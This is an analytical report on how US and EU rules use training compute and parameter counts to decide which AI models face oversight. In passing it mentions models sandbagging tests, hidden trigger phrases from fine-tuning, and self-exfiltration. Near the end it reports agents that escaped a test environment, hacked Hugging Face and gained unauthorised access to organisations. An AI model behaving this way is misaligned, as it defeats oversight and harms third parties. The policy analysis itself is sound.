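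Researchers have made some progress on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In the OpenAI follow-up, researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with villainous characters. These patterns grew stronger in misaligned models, and the researchers could change the models' behaviour by adjusting them. However, they found the patterns by running the models on text and observing their internal activity, and they already knew which models were misaligned. A regulator with an unfamiliar file would have neither advantage. Nobody can yet derive a reliable list of a model's capabilities from its weights.

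The remaining option is to test models, but tests also have problems. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, because a slightly different question may bring it out. A company can choose the tests that its model does well on. A developer can also make a model underperform deliberately, and a deceptive model could conceivably do this itself, which researchers call sandbagging. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, a tester who didn't know the trigger phrase could have asked questions for weeks and found nothing wrong.

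### Size as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute in regulation, do not dispute that it is a crude measure. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared their targets are.

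They argue that regulators need a way to choose which models to examine, because testing every model thoroughly is impractical. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run at about $70 million at 2024 prices, so a high threshold would not affect students and small firms. Capability tests would measure danger better, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Other laws also use crude filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without assuming that each of them is harmful.

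Parameter count shares some of compute's advantages and is even easier to check, since anyone with the model file can count the parameters. But Heim and Koessler rate its correlation with risk as only "low to medium", against "medium" for compute, and consider it easier to manipulate. A developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model without making it much more capable, or remove little-used parameters (pruning) without making it much less capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute already reflects parameter count, because models with more parameters require more compute to process the same amount of text. This is true of ordinary transformers, but in a mixture-of-experts model compute reflects only the parameters active for each token, so models trained with similar compute can have very different total parameter counts.

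Gupta and colleagues object mainly that a filter can miss dangerous models. A developer whose model is wrongly placed above the threshold wastes some money on tests, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested, and no later stage corrects the mistake. Distillation and better data make it easier for capable models to fall below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold in response, but as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, this brings in many more small companies and universities, and the filter then loses much of its purpose. Gupta and colleagues would have regulators also consider the data a model was trained on, which is sensible in principle but much harder to reduce to a number.

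The developer that trains the year's largest model is likely to be the first to reach some new and dangerous ability. Compute is a reasonable way to identify that developer in advance, but a poor way to find everyone who has the same ability two years later. Parameter count is worse for both purposes, and since mixture-of-experts designs became widespread, it is hard to see a good reason to prefer it as a threshold when the developer can report compute.

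The parameter count is still useful for describing a model. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep a register of the most advanced models. Developers would report the parameter count alongside compute, training data, a general description of the architecture and any test results, and no duty beyond registration would depend on the count alone. A misleading count would do limited harm because officials would also see the other information.

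The harder disagreement is over what happens after a model has passed through the filter. Heim and Koessler propose that developers repeat capability tests periodically and for each new family of models, but think minor variations may not need them, since testing every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome. The model that Betley and colleagues produced was a minor variation by any measure of size. The original, which its developer had approved, behaved well, but the version fine-tuned on 6,000 examples did not. Exempting small changes will let some like this through, but covering them means applying the rule to almost everyone who adapts a model for their own use.

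## The US federal government: from "tens of billions of parameters" in 2023 to the bills of 2026

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that used parameter count as a filter of this kind. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), placed duties on companies that developed "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is an older term for technology with both civilian and military or harmful applications. A model had to meet all five parts of the definition:

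1. Its developer trained it on broad data.
2. It generally learned by self-supervision, meaning from raw material such as text, without people labelling the right answers.
3. It contained "at least tens of billions of parameters".
4. People could apply it across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

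The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against dangerous requests did not exempt a model from the definition, which was sensible because fine-tuning can remove them cheaply.

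Because a model had to meet all five conditions, the parameter count could only exclude models from the definition. A model with 300 billion parameters and no dangerous abilities fell outside it, as did a model with 8 billion parameters and several dangerous abilities. The drafters presumably wanted to spare small developers, but they chose a vague threshold. "Tens of billions" suggests at least 20 billion, though a regulator might have argued for 10 billion and a developer for 30 billion. The drafters also did not specify whether to count total or active parameters, which can determine whether a mixture-of-experts model meets the threshold.

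The order defined a model weight as a numerical parameter inside a model that helps determine its outputs. It did not define "parameter", and its definition of a weight did not mention training, which distinguishes parameters from the settings that people choose. The wording therefore did not rule out counting the number of layers as a weight, though nobody was likely to claim that it was one.

### What developers had to report

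The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Developers had to report on the following:

- **Training:** their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from physical and cyber attack.
- **Weights:** who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.
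- **Tests:** the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Ownership and possession are separate because a developer can own weights stored on a cloud company's machines. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, companies also had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

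These provisions only required companies to report information. The order set no minimum level of security for the weights, so a company with poor security would have complied if it described that security honestly. Developers also did not need permission to train or release a model.

Companies also had to report planned training, before there was a model whose abilities could be tested. The order therefore instructed Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim thresholds until it did. The main threshold was $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations of training compute. Because integer operations counted, developers could not avoid reporting by training with whole-number arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower.

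Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Real training runs would take longer because they never sustain the theoretical maximum.

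None of the interim thresholds mentioned parameters, and the main one applied to any model above it. Compute, not the parameter count, was going to decide who reported, and the two measures were very far apart. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the usual estimate of training compute becomes

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

At $10^{26}$ FLOP, this gives a model of about 913 billion parameters. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained at the same ratio, takes $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the threshold. An ordinary transformer could therefore have 40 times as many parameters as the definition required and still fall below the compute threshold.

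The biological threshold had the opposite effect, covering models that the parameter count would have excluded. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion letters of DNA, with one token per letter, takes about $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is enough to exceed the threshold. The drafters evidently accepted that a small specialised model could be dangerous, at least in biology.

### GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the 2023 definition

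DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is newer and far more capable than GPT-3 but has fewer active parameters. The order had been revoked before DeepSeek built the model, and American officials would have had trouble getting reports from a Chinese company anyway, but the comparison shows that the definition's parameter threshold measured size rather than capability.

| Condition in the 2023 order | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
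|---|---|---|
| Broad data, self-supervision, many uses | Met | Met |
| Tens of billions of parameters, by total | Met (175 billion) | Met (552 billion) |
| Tens of billions of parameters, by active count | Met (175 billion) | Doubtful (16 billion) |
| Very good at seriously dangerous tasks, or easily modified to be | Very unlikely | Plausible for cyberattacks |
| Interim threshold of $10^{26}$ operations | Not met ($3.1 \times 10^{23}$) | Not met (about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ in pre-training) |

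The two models have similar total parameter counts, but counting only active parameters would cover the weaker model and might exclude the stronger one. Only the condition about dangerous tasks separates them correctly, and the evidence for that is indirect, because the DeepSeek model's strong results on agent tests suggest skill with computers but do not measure hacking.

The compute threshold does no better with this pair. V4.1-Flash's compute is about 1/23 of the threshold, although compute at least ranks the two models in the right order. A developer could also distil a capable model into an 8-billion-parameter student, which would be outside the definition whatever it had learned.

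### The revocation and the voluntary framework of June 2026

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect reports, along with the definition and the interim thresholds. It also ended an instruction to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report their foreign customers' largest training runs. Trump could end the reporting duties without a vote in Congress because they depended on a presidential order. Biden had already received the report on open-weight models that the order commissioned, which was published in 2024.

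*Executive Order 14409* (2026), a replacement of sorts that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no parameter count or compute threshold. It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, which agencies were to assess with classified tests that they had 60 days to develop. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting other officials.

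Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. The stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help accessing such models.

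The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance to develop or publish a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines), but a draft from May already ruled this out. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that earlier drafts provided for 90 days of early access.

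A capability test avoids the errors in the table above because it could cover V4.1-Flash and leave out GPT-3, whatever their sizes. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold, as it could with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and outsiders cannot check the result. The tests also do not cover biological weapons, which were first on the 2023 list.

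The bigger weakness is that a developer can decline to take part. This matters most when a company plans to publish its weights, because a government warning helps only before anyone has downloaded them. Federal policy as a whole was less voluntary than the framework. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require licences for two Anthropic models.

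### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed to make much of this compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which Mills describes as a direct response to the voluntary framework. The NSA would again evaluate models, but developers would have to give it full access, and it would test whether the models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

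The SAFE AI Act is less advanced. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares these two bills and a revised FRONTIER Act.

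| Proposal | Stage by early December 2026 | What it covers | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Referred to House committees; Trahan has since revised it | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties based on the developer's revenue and spending | A public report on the model; large developers also need a safety framework and a disclosure statement on file |
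| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | The most powerful models | Full access for the NSA to evaluate the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | A safety framework and outside checks, including government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction in the Senate | Advanced models | Government approval |

None of these bills is law. Transformer reports that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, however, would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. A separate Senate draft would also override state laws, according to *Senate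 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Compute and revenue in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 2023 order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, which California had meanwhile put into state law, but drops the parameter count. It defines a "frontier model" as any general-purpose model above that compute threshold, however many parameters it has.

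The FRONTIER Act still lists dangers much like those in the 2023 order, including weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. But a model had to be capable of something dangerous to meet the order's definition, while compute alone brings a model under the bill's rules. Its developer then has to assess whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This is a better arrangement because developers can tell whether they must assess a model before they know whether it is dangerous.

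The threshold counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, but the bill's approach suits models whose later training takes a lot of compute. It is awkward for small companies, though. Suppose a start-up spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model for dental practices, and the original model took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to build. If the original run counts toward the start-up's total, as the wording seems to allow, the start-up becomes a frontier developer and must publish a report on its version no later than the day it releases the model. A regulator worried about emergent misalignment might welcome this, but the requirement is out of proportion to such a small change.

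Large models can also stay below the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. To reach the threshold in pre-training alone, Moonshot AI would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. The bill also does not list a teacher model's compute among what counts toward a student model's total.

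Under the bill, the Commerce official in charge of the rules could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill requires a review at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can afford to cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a developer can get the same dangerous ability with less compute. Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold.

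*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of duties for frontier developers, based on revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer has to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. "Large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, must also adopt a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. "Very large" developers, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

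### Weights in the FRONTIER Act

The bill corrects the 2023 definition of a model weight. It defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The training requirement excludes the learning rate and the number of layers. The definition would cover the 196 billion trained values in DeepSeek's lookup memory if a model of that design crossed the threshold.

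Under the bill, a large developer's safety framework must cover how it protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer must follow the security plan it publishes, whereas the 2023 order required companies to describe their security to the government. This duty depends on revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would not count as "large". The bill would not require it to adopt a framework, even though its weights might be as valuable to a thief as any other developer's.

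The duty to report a theft is broader. Any frontier developer that has good reason to believe someone has accessed, altered or copied its weights without permission must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this applies even if the theft caused no harm. Fines run to $1 million a day, so a company that concealed a theft for 30 days past the deadline could owe up to $30 million, which may be less than the bad publicity would cost a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

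The bill would still let developers publish their weights, but it treats publication as a possible "substantial modification", even if the model has been available through a website for months. If the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a new report before or at the same time as the weights, which can leave others little time to react.

The July text would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including its use inside the company. If the weights are public, such an order might stop the developer from distributing the model further, but it could not affect existing copies.

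### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight releases?

The objection that the SAFE AI Act draft would end open-weight releases rests on the same limit. According to Transformer, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network while carrying out an unrelated task, a developer that had published the model's weights could not cut off the user or repair the copy the agent was running on, but might still have to pay for the damage. Its liability would grow with every download, so a cautious company could stop publishing frontier models.

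The sponsors did not discuss open weights when they announced the outline. Jacobs described the power to stop a model as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger, which suggests that they do not intend a general ban. That description does not address liability, which could discourage publication even without a ban. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that the sponsors were still seeking feedback on the text, so they may yet change the parts that worry open-weight developers.

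The strength of the objection depends on whom the final text holds responsible after someone else changes the weights. Sun and colleagues' distinction between model and system would help here. If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model and the new version attacks someone, that company is a more obvious defendant than the original developer. Exempting the original developer in such cases would remove much of its risk, and open-weight releases could probably continue. It would also weaken the developer's incentive to consider, before publishing, how easily others could make the model dangerous.

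Under such an exemption, a developer would still be liable for a model that was dangerous as published, which seems fair. Enforcement abroad is harder. The large open-weight models described earlier come from companies in China and France. An American court could hold an American developer liable much more easily than it could collect damages from Moonshot AI, so a strict rule might reduce the number of American open-weight models without much reducing the number that Americans can download.

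## The EU AI Act: from one billion parameters to a threshold in training compute

Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must follow the EU AI Act's rules for such models, wherever the company is based. A company based outside the Union usually has to appoint a representative in the Union before offering a model there. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

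Like the American order of 2023, the Act mentions a parameter count, but the count appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duties by itself. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model without numbers, as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, but the definition does not require this. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

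Recital 98 adds that a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general enough if its developer trained it on a large amount of data, using self-supervision at scale. The recital does not specify how much data is large. A developer could train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens or on 20 trillion, and the second run would take a thousand times as much compute.

### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

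Developers needed a simpler test, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supplied one. The Commission decided that it could not list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do. It instead set a single threshold in training compute, because compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

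Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission treats language as the most important of these because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The test is only indicative and has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets the test but is not general-purpose. A model below $10^{23}$ FLOP can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A chess model fails the test at any amount of compute because it generates neither language nor pictures.

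The same reasoning probably excludes a model trained only on DNA, which the 2023 American order specifically covered. Even the EU's rules for the riskiest models apply only to general-purpose ones, so a narrow model could be dangerous and still fall outside them.

To see what the threshold assumes, take a model with exactly one billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, it reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after

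$$\frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 16.7 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

That is more than 800 times the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind recommended in its Chinchilla study. Developers do train small models for this long to save on running costs, but a developer that followed the Chinchilla ratio could build a model with almost 29 billion parameters without crossing the threshold. The guidelines would still suggest that this was not a general-purpose AI model, even though it had far more than the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98.

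The Commission had proposed a lower figure when it consulted the public in April and May 2025. Several of the reference models in that draft had taken less than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The Commission later dropped those models as unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, and raised the threshold to fit the remaining ones. The change spares researchers a good deal of paperwork, but it also means that the threshold partly reflects a choice about whom to regulate, since the Commission selected the reference models by who had made them.

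### Eight small models

The European Commission published calculations for eight models without naming them. Model B generates images and the others are language models. The table lists all eight by size.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Compute, in units of $10^{23}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 |
| B | 1 billion | 200,000 GPU hours | about 1 |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 GPU hours | 6.5 |
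| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 |
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 0.75 |

The largest model, A, took the least compute and is the only one clearly below the threshold. Its figure comes from what the guidelines call the architecture-based approach, which for an ordinary transformer is the familiar formula:

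$$6 \times 3.8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.3 \times 10^{12} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

With 4.4 trillion training tokens instead of 3.3 trillion, model A would have reached the threshold at the same size.

For model H the Commission used the hardware-based approach, which works from the machines and not from the model:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of graphics processors (GPUs), $L$ is the time they ran in seconds, $H$ is each GPU's theoretical peak in operations per second, and $U$ is the share of that peak they achieved. Model H used 370,000 GPU hours, or about 1.33 billion GPU seconds. The Commission took a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assumed the processors achieved half of it. The product is about $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which the guidelines give as $6.5 \times 10^{23}$. This puts a model with a billion parameters well over the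 threshold, even though one almost four times as large is under it.

I would expect the two methods to agree roughly, and for model H they may not. — 

By the formula, a model of that size would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is three times as many as models C and E had, and more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash in 2026. The processors may have run at much less than half their peak speed, or some of the GPU hours may have gone to other work, such as running a larger teacher model. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison with model A, because model C has less than a sixth of A's parameters and exceeds the threshold by the formula alone.

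Another weakness of the formula is that it counts a repeated token like a new one, although the hundredth pass through the same text improves a model less than the first. Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of text, about a fifth of what GPT-3 was trained on, and trained the model on them 164 times.

A developer may use either method, or another, if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company could in good faith report $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model that actually took $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the Act's higher threshold of $10^{25}$. Operations count equally at any precision, so training in fewer bits does not lower the total.

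### Distilled and quantised models

The compute a developer must count depends on the threshold. For $10^{23}$ FLOP, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For $10^{25}$, developers should as a rule count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any teacher model used in distillation.

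Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 500 billion tokens of private training text for a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and writing the text takes another $10^{23}$. The student's total for the higher threshold is only about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, even if the teacher took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. For the lower threshold, only the $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ spent on training the student counts, which would suggest that the student is not a general-purpose model. The Commission could still treat it as one if someone noticed that it was versatile.

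Quantisation is simpler when the original developer does it. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the developer does to the model afterwards. A company that stores its own model in four bits has therefore not made a new model, and its duties continue. Distillation is less clear. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends, but a student model may have a large pre-training run of its own, which would suggest that it is a separate model.

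### Where parameters appear in the duties

The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters. The developer must also give information about the architecture and parameters to companies that build the model into their own products.

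Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form on which developers report the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. This total is easy to report for an ordinary transformer, but for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it depends on whether the developer includes the lookup memory. Neither total shows how few parameters are active.

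Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, this can happen before training starts. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

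The Commission can also designate a model below the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, which matters for capable models in that range, such as V4.1-Flash. Annex XIII lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters and followed by the training data, compute, test results and number of users. No particular parameter count is decisive.

A developer whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission strongly advises it to include the parameter count in its evidence. The developer cannot win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that the risk is absent.

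Publishing the parameters can reduce a developer's duties. A company that releases the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because the parameters reveal little about either.

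The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission. A model also does not qualify if its developer charges for access or hosts it only on a website that carries paid advertising. The developer may still sell optional support, and may forbid clearly dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

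The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot AI would cross $10^{25}$ FLOP after training it on about 16 trillion tokens, about a third as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. A model of that size would very likely lose the exemption whatever its licence. The developer has to secure the parameters of a model above the threshold, whereas below it the parameters must be public for the model to qualify for the exemption.

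The developer of a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it. The AI Office counts the theft of parameters as a serious incident that the developer must report, including self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights outside the developer's control. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model. It requires protection across the model's life only "if appropriate", which leaves room for a developer to protect the weights until release and then publish them.

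### The one-third rule

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. As an indicative limit, the Commission's guidelines treat another company that modifies the model as a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison. If a company trains a model with $P$ parameters on $D_{\text{new}}$ further tokens, after the original developer trained it on $D$, the ratio is

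$$\frac{6 \times P \times D_{\text{new}}}{6 \times P \times D} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D}$$

The limit is therefore a third as many tokens as before, whatever the model's size. For V4.1-Flash, that is 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, a data set about the size of the one that made GPT-4o misaligned, would use 6 million tokens, or 1/2,500,000 of the limit. Quantisation by an outside company also falls far below the limit because it involves little or no training.

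If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for any other. Oddly, this makes the limit for a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP ten times lower when the developer keeps that figure secret than when it publishes it.

A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case the modified model has systemic risk too, and the company takes on the full duties of assessment and security. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large now.

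The dental start-up that might have to publish a report under the FRONTIER Act would have no duties as a provider in the EU, which is much more reasonable. But the one-third rule is a very weak test of danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. Under the guidelines, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the European Commission could in principle pursue a company that did serious damage with a small change. In its FAQ, however, the Commission states the rule more firmly, saying that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. A company that relied on that wording could fairly complain if the Commission pursued it over a smaller change.

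The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that an original developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and consider in its risk assessment how easily others could make the model dangerous.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking the model rules in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

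The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, with questions on safety and security and on copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. A developer that gives a false or misleading answer can be fined for that alone.

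On 11 September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it later asked for more, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing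 the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The exemption fits badly with regulating the model-building stage, because a model can do harm before its release. The Commission's guidelines contain two possible arguments that the Act applies. First, if the escaped model shared its pre-training run with one already on the market, both may count as the same model. Second, a model counts as being on the market when a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. The Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, has not considered either argument.

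The AI Office also has limited means to check what developers tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the office's safety unit has only about 40 people. In a November open letter, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify these declarations, including the compute figures that determine which duties apply.

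### Can the thresholds keep up?

The main change to the Act in 2026 was a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. They postponed most rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 or later. They did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). They also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. This ban is a rule about use and applies to models of any size.

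The largest models are now trained with far more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed American threshold of the same size. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at about $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and argued that the rule would burden smaller developers. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, the hardware for a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP cost about $7 million, which many companies can afford.

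The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks or other indicators alongside compute. Unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act, it may lower the threshold as well as raise it. It can revise the $10^{23}$ figure even more easily, because that figure appears only in nonbinding guidelines.

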